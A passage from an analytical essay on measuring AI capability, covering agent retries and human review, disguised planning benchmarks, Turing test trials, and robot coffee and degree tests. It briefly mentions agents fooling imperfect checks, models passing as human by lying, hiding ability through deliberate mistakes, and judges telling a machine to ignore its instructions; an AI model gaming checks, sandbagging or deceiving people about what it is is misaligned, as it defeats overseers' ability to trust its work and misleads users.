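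Retries have limits that the simple formula doesn't capture. On the two-hour tasks that GPT-5 always failed, a hundred attempts would have been no better than one. When the check is imperfect, retrying also makes it more likely that a cheating run will be accepted. Suppose an agent solves a hard task honestly in 5% of runs and fools the check in another 4%. Someone who reruns it until a run passes will get a fake solution 44% of the time.

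Human review can catch what automatic checks miss, and it can be worthwhile even when it takes considerable time. If a task takes a person $T$ hours, reviewing an agent's attempt takes $r$ hours, and the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then the expected time is $r + (1-p)T$, assuming the person redoes the task after a failed attempt. This is less than $T$ whenever $r < pT$. At a 50% success rate, delegation saves time if review takes less than half as long as the work. This explains how programmers could hand over large projects to agents that often failed, though the calculation leaves out the consequences of errors the reviewer misses.

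Review helps least when judging the work is as hard as doing it. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks. Producing ten designs instead of one wouldn't help much if an expert had to study all ten to learn that none was useful.

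Ordinary work seems to contain a good deal of this. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore somewhere near three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure of 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons and finds a much larger gap, with estimates based on METR's chart 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates are extrapolated from models' scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are somewhat doubtful. METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real work, so "wrong" is too strong a word for its chart. But in March, Redwood Research put the gap between METR's tasks and AI companies' internal tasks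 at only a factor of two or three and thought it wasn't growing quickly, whereas Naam says it is.

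## Planning problems with the meaning removed

Planning puzzles, unlike open-ended work, have complete rules, and a short program can check any answer. Researchers can change every word in a puzzle without changing its solution, which should defeat a system that only remembers similar examples. For several years, language models' failures on these reworded puzzles were among the best evidence for the reasoning claim, which holds that the models cannot plan in situations unlike their training data.

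### Three blocks, twice

A *classical planning* problem describes a small world with no chance events and no hidden information. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before anyone can take it, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. Write $\text{pre}(a)$ for the preconditions of action $a$, $\text{add}(a)$ for the facts it makes true and $\text{del}(a)$ for those it makes false. The action is possible in state $s$ if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the state

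$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

The goal is also a set of facts, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that makes them all true. Finding a plan can require an enormous search, but a checker can verify one in a single pass by applying this formula to each action in turn. The checker rejects the plan if an action's preconditions are false or if the goal is unmet at the end.

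In Blocksworld, the best-known example, a hand rearranges blocks on a table one at a time. The hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone. The goal is A on B and B on C. Someone who starts with the first half of the goal will move C aside, put A on B, and then have to take A off again to move B. The shortest plan builds the tower from the bottom and takes six steps.

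*Mystery Blocksworld* is the same puzzle with misleading words. "Clear", meaning nothing is on top of a block, becomes "province". "On the table" becomes "planet", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", and "holding" becomes "pain". A block on top of another "craves" it, so the goal is that A craves B and B craves C.

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
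| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

Under the disguised rules, "feast C from A" requires "C craves A", "province C" and "harmony" to be true. The action then makes those three facts false and makes "pain C" and "province A" true. A plan that began with "attack A", which requires "province A", would fail at once because that fact is false at the start. The solver has to consult the rules each time, whereas in the plain version everyone knows that you can't lift a block from under another.

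A harsher disguise replaces the words with random strings of letters and digits. Neither disguise affects a conventional planning program, which doesn't use the words' meanings. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowledge of particular puzzles.

### Why a drop looked like proof of recall

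*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned such puzzles into a test for language models. Its main set contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4 already suggested copying. GPT-4 succeeded 87% of the time when the prompt showed a solved problem and then repeated it with only part of the goal, so that the same plan still worked. Its success rate was 34% when it had to produce a plan for a new problem.

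Disguising the problems made the skeptics' case much stronger. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 plain problems when given no worked example. It solved one when the names were replaced with misleading words and none when they were replaced with random strings. They argued that reasoning should survive a change of names, so GPT-4's success on the plain version probably came from matching patterns.

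They also had a checker point out the errors in GPT-4's failed plans, and let GPT-4 try again up to 15 times. It then solved 41 of 50 plain problems it had previously failed, but only 5 of 50 disguised ones. In a later test, researchers gave GPT-4 the translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms, and it still solved only 10%.

A drop shows that a model uses the meanings of words, but not that it uses nothing else. The problems it still solves in disguise are evidence of an ability that doesn't depend on those meanings. GPT-4 solved almost none of the disguised problems, so the skeptical reading was reasonable. That reading would be weaker for a model that kept half its successes. People might do worse on the disguised version too, but the study didn't test this. Its 50 participants each tried one plain problem, and 39 found a valid plan.

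### The first reasoning model

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it within a week. The model solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. No earlier model listed in the paper had reached 5% on the misleading version. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in Logistics, a puzzle about moving packages by truck and plane, where o1-preview solved 94% of plain problems and 52% of disguised ones.

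But its success rate fell to 23.6% on plain Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. Apple's puzzle study later reported a similar weakness on longer problems. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave the model goals that no plan could achieve, it identified them as impossible only 27% of the time, and in 54% of cases it produced a full plan anyway. An ordinary checker can reject such a plan but can't show that no plan exists, which is what someone needs to know when asking whether a computer network is safe from attack.

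Kambhampati and his co-authors had called earlier language models approximate retrievers, but they wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as an approximate reasoner, and they thought it was fundamentally different from its predecessors. Their remaining objections were that it was unreliable on harder problems, expensive, and unable to guarantee a correct answer.

This response concedes much of what matters for paradigm skepticism, since reinforcement learning is part of the current paradigm. The lack of guarantees is also a weaker objection than the inability to plan. People's plans have no guarantee either, and Valmeekam and colleagues showed that pairing o1 with a checker prevents the combined system from ever returning an invalid plan.

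### Language models against the best planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of puzzle from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. Problems in PlanBench's main set have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, whereas these tasks include Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. Other tasks involve elevators, planetary rovers, and sandwiches for children with allergies.

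Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. The prompt contained the formal rules, the task, two solved examples from other puzzles and a list of common mistakes. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. The table gives results from the 2026 version of the paper, which added newer models.

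| System | Plain tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Disguised as a share of plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 100% |

GPT-4.1 solved none of the tasks once the meaningful words were removed, as the skeptics would have predicted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks without those words, and nearly matched the best planner on that version. On Kambhampati's own test, recent models do far better than his account of their predecessors would suggest.

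The long plans also count against LeCun's argument from compounding errors. The models produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. Many of those steps are probably repetitive, but a plan with any mistake fails the check.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 plain tasks over Scorpion Maidu matters less. With one attempt per task, luck can move a model's total by several tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 39 disguised Blocksworld tasks but only 35 plain ones, and the random strings are very unlikely to have helped it. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu also varies widely by puzzle, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 sandwich tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but on the rover tasks Scorpion Maidu led 31 to 16. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the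 same pattern of actions repeats.

### Did the disguise work?

The best objection to these results is that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the disguised problems. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Transport, Sokoban (a game of pushing boxes) and Floortile (in which robots paint a floor) from their structure alone. It could then use strategies it had learned for the familiar versions. For example, in Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and built the goal from there.

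It never identified the other four puzzles. It solved 104 plain tasks and 97 disguised ones on the four puzzles it recognised, compared with 141 and 134 on the four it didn't. Disguising the tasks lowered its total by seven in each group, so recognition doesn't explain why it did so well.

Even when Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the puzzle, doing so took some reasoning. It worked out which puzzle it was facing and then solved large new examples of it, whereas GPT-4 gained little even when researchers gave it the translation. Still, a skeptic can point out that all eight puzzles were public before these models were trained, and that a model might exploit a familiar structure without naming it. A fairer test would use puzzles with newly invented rules, since renaming an old puzzle leaves its structure intact.

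Random strings may also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to planning. A person tracking dozens of them would probably make copying mistakes and want to rename everything first. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. It may therefore have failed some tasks because it ran out of tokens. The remaining gap is poor evidence of recall unless someone shows that competent human planners don't have a similar gap.

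The computing resources that language models need are a serious objection to using them this way. The conventional planners run on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solve tasks in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of specialised memory. But this has little bearing on whether the models can plan. An agent with tools could translate a problem into formal rules and run a conventional planner, so a test that forbids tools understates what the current paradigm can do.

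### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is generally much harder, and they say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage there. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on this task. The model found the shortest plans for some problems that required collecting more than 100 blocks from different towers into one. It could also find them when the problem was presented as an abstract graph with no mention of blocks, though it began failing at the equivalent of around 90 blocks.

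These problems have a shortcut. When no two of the $n$ wanted blocks share a tower and the bottom one is already on the table, the shortest plan has length

$$C = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i + 2(n-1),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of blocks on top of wanted block $i$. Moving each obstacle to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each wanted block after the first. A simple recipe therefore always gives the best plan, with no need to compare alternatives.

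When the researchers put two wanted blocks in each tower, the recipe stopped working. Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58% of problems, but it found the shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% too long. Even on the easier version it found the shortest plan for only 21%, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that the model tracks the optimum with "near-perfect precision". The conventional planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each. These results are much weaker evidence that language models can find efficient plans than that they can find valid ones.

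### Results that point the other way

Some recent papers still report that language models plan badly, though mostly from tests of older models. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests the separate skills a planner needs, with 1,040 questions across 13 kinds of puzzle. Its February 2026 version concludes that even the best models have a long way to go. The top model, o1-preview, predicted the effects of an action correctly 89% of the time. But it listed exactly the actions possible in a given state only 44% of the time, and when asked for an action that could never become possible, it gave a correct answer only 12% of the time.

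The newest models they tested were o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS, none of them at the frontier in 2026. They also limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for GPT OSS, which is very little for models that reason in writing. DeepSeek-R1 scored below DeepSeek V3, a model without the same reasoning training, on six of the eight skills. The limit probably cut it off before it finished. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what a model can do with a higher token limit.

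In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi found a larger effect of renaming than Corrêa and colleagues had with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They replaced the names of facts in Blocksworld a few at a time without changing the puzzle itself, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model always attempted an answer, but it produced more malformed and impossible actions as the familiar words disappeared. Their careful experiment shows that words matter, but the result is unlikely to represent the best models of late 2026. Even 67.5%, the score with the original names, is low for problems that a simple exhaustive search can solve, and o1-preview had scored 97.8% on similarly small ones two years earlier.

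All these puzzles supply the rules in full, which seldom happens in real life. (Games whose rules the player has to discover are a separate test.) In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues divided real-world planning into knowing which actions are available and what they do, and putting those actions in a workable order. They thought language models had an advantage at the first part because of their broad knowledge, but were very bad at the second. The best models can now often do the second part too, at least when the rules are exact and every action works as described.

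## Passing as human in conversation

The oldest test of machine intelligence is the *imitation game*, now called the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, which both try to seem human, and then says which is which. The judge may ask about anything. Turing thought the question "can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he proposed the game as a testable replacement. For decades, many people expected that a machine able to pass it would be about as intelligent as a person.

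### Five minutes with two strangers

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in May 2026, reports the first controlled trials in which a machine passed this version of the game. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants spent four rounds as the judge and four as the human competing against the machine. Judges chatted with the human and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

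The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts each. The plain prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and supplied the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o with the plain prompt. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. If they couldn't tell the difference, the figure would be about 50%.

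| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups | 15-minute games (Prolific) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

The last column comes from a later trial with 205 new participants and 396 games, which Jones and Bergen ran to check whether five minutes had been too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. Judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages and still couldn't pick out the human.

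LLaMa's pass is less certain than GPT-4.5's. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do not identify the human significantly more often than chance, and a small trial can miss a real difference. LLaMa won 49 of 108 games with undergraduate judges. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 36% to 55%, so those judges may have had a modest ability to spot it.

Judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they would have done better by guessing at random. This means they did notice a difference between it and the real people, but drew the wrong conclusion. A judge who knew about this pattern could have reversed every verdict and been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that, in one sense, GPT-4.5 was therefore not indistinguishable from a person. They suggest testing whether people improve when they can practice and learn the right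 answers.

### What the judges looked for

Turing imagined judges asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but only 12% of the games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50%. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went.

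The models' scores also had little to do with how capable they were. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with either prompt, yet the persona doubled its success rate. GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs but did no better than ELIZA, which can do neither. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be sarcastic or rude. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models were winning because they made mistakes the way a person would. He added that they could appear human but were less able to figure out how on their own.

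Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because to pass, a machine has to seem more human than about half of the real people it faces. ELIZA supports their point, since it relied on such tricks and reached only 23%. A machine that passes must hold a coherent conversation on whatever the judge brings up. No computer could do that when Turing wrote, but every leading model can now, so the result seems to depend on which side better fits the judge's idea of a person. Unlike GPT-4.5, the human players were not told to act like an introvert who uses slang, and Jones and Bergen suggest they might have matched it if they had been.

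Passing is therefore weak evidence of general ability, but quite good evidence that a system can deceive strangers. Jones describes the test as a game about lying. The Singapore Consensus lists persuasion among the abilities that could undermine human control, and a scammer needs to be convincing for only a few minutes. Keeping up a false identity for months would take much more than these trials measured.

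### Two hours with a determined judge

Long before these trials, people wrote stricter versions of the Turing test so that a pass would mean more. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the test by 2029. According to Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

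Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee of three, on which each man has a seat, appoints three judges and three human competitors. Each judge interviews the machine and the three humans by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The machine then has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
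- The judges rank all four from least to most human, and the machine's median rank at least equals that of two of the three people.

People often describe the judges as experts, but the rules leave that to the committee.

Even a perfect imitator could fail through bad luck. Suppose the judges can't tell the machine from the people, and each guesses at random which of the four is the machine. The chance that at least two judges are fooled is $0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$. If there are no ties, the chance of meeting the ranking condition is only one half. The rules require at least three such trials in each session but don't specify how many the machine must pass. If one is enough, the repeated trials considerably improve Kurzweil's chances.

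Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) requires interviews of at least two hours. The judges and human competitors must all have an expert understanding of AI and how it fails, and must try in good faith to make the machine lose. The difficulty comes almost entirely from who the judges are and how long they have, because the pass mark is low. At least half the judges have to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors, so with five competitors it has to beat only one.

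In October 2025, the median forecast for this test was May 2029. Forecasters responding that month to Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass Kurzweil and Kapor's version before 2030. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, put the chance at 52% in November, according to the market page *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. These forecasts are all about a year old and predate the models of 2026.

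The published trials don't show which site is closer to the truth. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's success rate was 65% in five-minute games and 56% in 15-minute ones. That drop could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if more time helped the judges. The most successful judges typed nonsense or tried tricks such as telling the machine to ignore its instructions. Few people thought to do this, but experts surely would.

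Other forecasting questions have used the test as one requirement among several. A Metaculus question about the first "weakly general" AI requires a result equivalent to winning a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest that no longer runs, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*. Metaculus resolved a separate question about the medal as ambiguous. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* describes a harder question, about the first general AI, that requires a two-hour test in which people can also send images and audio. The median forecast for the harder question was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, but it also depends on the question's other requirements.

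### Too clever or too honest to pass

A machine can fail the Turing test because it knows too much. In Jones and Bergen's trials, some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who chose the human for not knowing something that any AI would know. Turing anticipated this problem in his 1950 paper, where the machine takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong. He explains that it would make mistakes on purpose. A model that can prove new theorems has to hide far more ability than that for two hours, never answering too well or too fast.

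To pass as human, a machine also has to lie about what it is. Kurzweil pointed out in 2002 that it would have to invent a life story, while its human rivals could use their own. AI companies have since trained their chatbots to say that they are AIs. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* calls the resulting failures false negatives, because a chatbot that says it is an AI fails regardless of its abilities.

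Traders in Manifold's *AGI When?* have argued about what this means for the bet. One thought that nobody would train an AI to lie as well as the test demands, so Kapor should win under the rules as written, unless he concedes because he thinks AI has become clever enough. Another had suggested that Kapor winning because a machine was too intelligent would violate the spirit of the bet. The reply was that Kapor had always written about imitation, which he knew took more than intelligence.

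The reply describes Kapor's position accurately. It also means that the outcome in 2029 could be weak evidence about paradigm skepticism. If no machine passes, the reason might be that AI lacks some human quality, or that nobody with a leading model wanted to build a machine that lies convincingly. So someone who expects general agents by 2029 could consistently bet, with Kapor, that no machine will pass.

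### Did the goalposts move?

Decades before any machine passed the test, critics argued that it was the wrong signpost. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rulebook. People outside would think he understood Chinese. Searle concluded that a program could give all the right answers without understanding anything. Even if he is right, AI agents could still be dangerous, because a system can do harm without understanding what it is doing.

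A year later the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that simply looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation. It would pass as human, though no one would call it intelligent. A reader's comment in Leiter Reports (2026) uses the same argument against any definition of general intelligence based on which tasks a system can do.

Block showed that passing isn't the same thing as intelligence by imagining a machine that looks up its replies in a table of whole conversations, but that machine could never exist. English carries roughly one bit of information per character. If a judge sends four messages of 300 characters, the table needs replies for about $2^{1200} \approx 10^{361}$ interrogations, and the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Any real machine that passes must therefore be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations.

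In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the Turing test was too narrow. He imagined islanders who have seen no flying animal except seagulls, and who count something as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull. Aeroplanes and bats would fail their test. By the same logic, an intelligent machine that hadn't lived a human life would fail a test of seeming human.

The strict versions also predate the results. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test by fooling 33% of judges in five-minute chats, The Daily Dot reported. The 30% threshold came from Turing, who had forecast that by about 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 exceeds that threshold even without its persona, and ELIZA comes close. *How hard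 should the Turing test be?* records that neither party to the bet accepted the 2014 result, even though it would have won Kurzweil the bet.

Still, many people gave up on the test only after machines began to pass. Jones and Bergen released their first results in March 2025, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. That October, according to Communications of the ACM, researchers who met in London to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper agreed it was time to retire the test. Nature's *AI language models killed the Turing test* (2025) said that imitation had never been the same as intelligence. A *Science* article described in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) proposes judging AI partly by whether working with it makes people more capable. Andrew Ng has suggested a version of the test in which the machine does a job instead of chatting.

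Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AI already has general intelligence. They say that skeptics who respond to each success by predicting failure just beyond it show "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". The Turing test is only part of their case. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that no single test is definitive but that evidence accumulates.

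This complaint about skeptics has some force in general, but the Turing test is a poor example of it. The main objections to the test had been published by 1990, and the later trials provided new evidence for them. If GPT-4o had easily beaten ELIZA and GPT-4.5 had done equally well with either prompt, it would be much harder to argue that the test measures something other than ability.

Only the skeptics who said why machines would fail have something to explain. Kapor argued that most knowledge of human life is never written down, so a computer that learned from books could not fool a smart judge who asked about the "quintessentially human". In the trials, questions about human experience were among the least effective a judge could ask. Jones and Bergen attribute this to how much people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. The trials were short chats with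 untrained judges, so Kapor may still win his bet, but his main reason for expecting to win looks considerably weaker than it did in 2002.

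## Making coffee, finishing college and holding a job

Several other well-known tests require a machine to make coffee in a stranger's house, earn a degree, assemble furniture or do a paid job, with no imitation involved. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranked three of them by apparent difficulty, with coffee the easiest, then the degree, then the job. Language models have since become good at written coursework and at parts of many office jobs, but no robot is known to have passed the coffee test, so making coffee may well turn out to be harder than earning a degree.

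### Coffee in a strange house

The coffee test began in 2007, when Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told an interviewer that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes his reasoning that someone who makes coffee in an unfamiliar house draws on 10 or 20 years of learning to walk, open doors, recover from wrong turns and recognise a coffee machine. Wozniak thought a robot would have to learn all this too, because nobody could program those skills. Charcoal Design replied that the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without learning the game as he had, because its programmers did the learning. If making coffee is like playing chess, a robot could do it without general intelligence.

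Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to rule out such shortcuts. In their test, a robot starts at the front door of a home whose owner has agreed to take part but has no connection with the robot's makers. It has to knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

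They wanted to test whether a machine could combine many skills for one purpose. Robotics researchers usually set up each problem in advance, whereas this robot has to find the problems as well as solve them. A database of every coffee maker on the market wouldn't be enough, because counters, cupboards and containers differ too. They thought cheating would be extremely difficult, and that a 10-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in different ones. The version people usually quote, from a 2012 paper by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and co-authors, requires only that the robot "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee".

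No published trial seems to have followed the full rules of the coffee test. Most coffee-making robots have worked in familiar places. In January 2024, the humanoid Figure 01 operated a pod coffee machine after learning from videos of people doing it. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a robot operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. A robot trained this way may fail when the counter is higher or the machine is different. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls this kind of generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity.

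Many recent cooking demonstrations leave the same doubt. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, describe a robot that fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. The robot was in a model apartment that its makers could have prepared, although they had also begun testing 100 of the robots in households. In December 2026, a humanoid from Tau Robotics made the company's founder a burger and cleaned up afterwards. Edwards (2026), in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*, notes that the video is one continuous take, shown at four times real speed. A single take rules out editing between steps, but viewers can't tell how many earlier takes failed.

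### Thirty rented homes

The best-documented trial in unfamiliar homes tested a robot on chores other than making coffee. Brett Adcock (2026), chief executive of the robotics company Figure, announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its model Helix 2.5. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold a towel and place it in a basket. According to the Chinese news report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from 腾讯科技, Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure.

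The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to another Chinese report, 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Using the same hardware, Figure also tested a model that had learned from the same examples of the chores but had not first trained on Index, the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour. That model succeeded 9% of the time.

Helix 2.5 had not seen the homes or objects before, but it had trained on all three chores elsewhere. That is fair by the standards of Adams and colleagues, who expected a child to practise in other people's kitchens. But the result weakens their claim that the test is hard to cheat. They assumed that the only economical way to make coffee in any home was to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. Figure's robot handled unfamiliar homes fairly well after training on three chores, so a robot might one day make coffee almost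 anywhere without being able to learn a similar chore, such as ironing a shirt.

A robot that fails 44% of the time is also well short of a reliable 10-year-old. Apple reported a higher success rate in November. Its HALO system trained in 1,000 virtual homes and then succeeded 91% of the time in real interiors it had not seen, according to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026). The two rates are weak evidence of which system is better, because each company chose its own tasks.

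A smaller demonstration is more relevant to the dispute about language models. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a humanoid in a kitchen the robot had not seen before. The model looks through the robot's camera, decides what to do and calls ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The software stores images of the room so the model can return to things it no longer sees, and reports failed actions so the model can try something else. The robot gathered bags of coffee, though it didn't brew any, and threw away cartons whose contents had gone bad. When someone asked for "my medicine", which was out of view, the model used the stored images to find it. Two successful demonstrations don't show how often the system fails.

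Traders in a small play-money market have given robots a 56% chance of passing the coffee test before 2029. Wozniak no longer holds his original view. Assembly Magazine reports that he came to expect humanoids to be a common sight in homes, and that he challenged inventors to build one that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee.

### Passing exams without going to class

Goertzel proposed the robot college student test in 2012. He said he would accept that AGI existed when a robot could attend a university "in the same way as humans" and earn a degree. The test is distinctive because the robot must learn from teachers, books and other students over several years.

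Language models can pass exams without making coffee, finishing college or holding a job. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that ChatGPT scored above the 80th percentile on Advanced Placement exams in statistics and biology, which American high-school students take for college credit. Ernest Davis, who helped write Marcus's lists of tasks, warns in a chapter for the OECD that human exams can be misleading when given to AI, because they were designed to tell human beings apart. An examiner can ask about a few topics because a student who knows those has usually learned the rest of the course and can use it, but examiners can't assume the same of a language model.

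A model's training data also covers most of the undergraduate syllabus, so the model could earn top marks in every course without learning anything from the lectures, which would defeat the purpose of the test. Courses on material that was unpublished when the model was trained would be fairer.

No AI is known to have completed a degree on Goertzel's terms. One practical obstacle is that developers replace AI models in less time than a degree takes. A machine that began a four-year degree when ChatGPT came out in 2022 would have graduated in 2026, after its developer had replaced the model many times. Goertzel's wording doesn't specify whether a replacement counts as the same student. If it does, the student may improve because engineers retrained it rather than because it learned in class.

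### Flat-pack furniture

Sources disagree about who proposed the flat-pack furniture test. *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research* (2019) credits Tony Severyns, while the encyclopedia entry *Artificial general intelligence* credits Marcus. The machine has to unpack a piece of furniture, "read the instructions and assemble the item as described, correctly installing all fixtures". This requires understanding diagrams and precise handwork, and an early mistake may not show until a later part won't fit.

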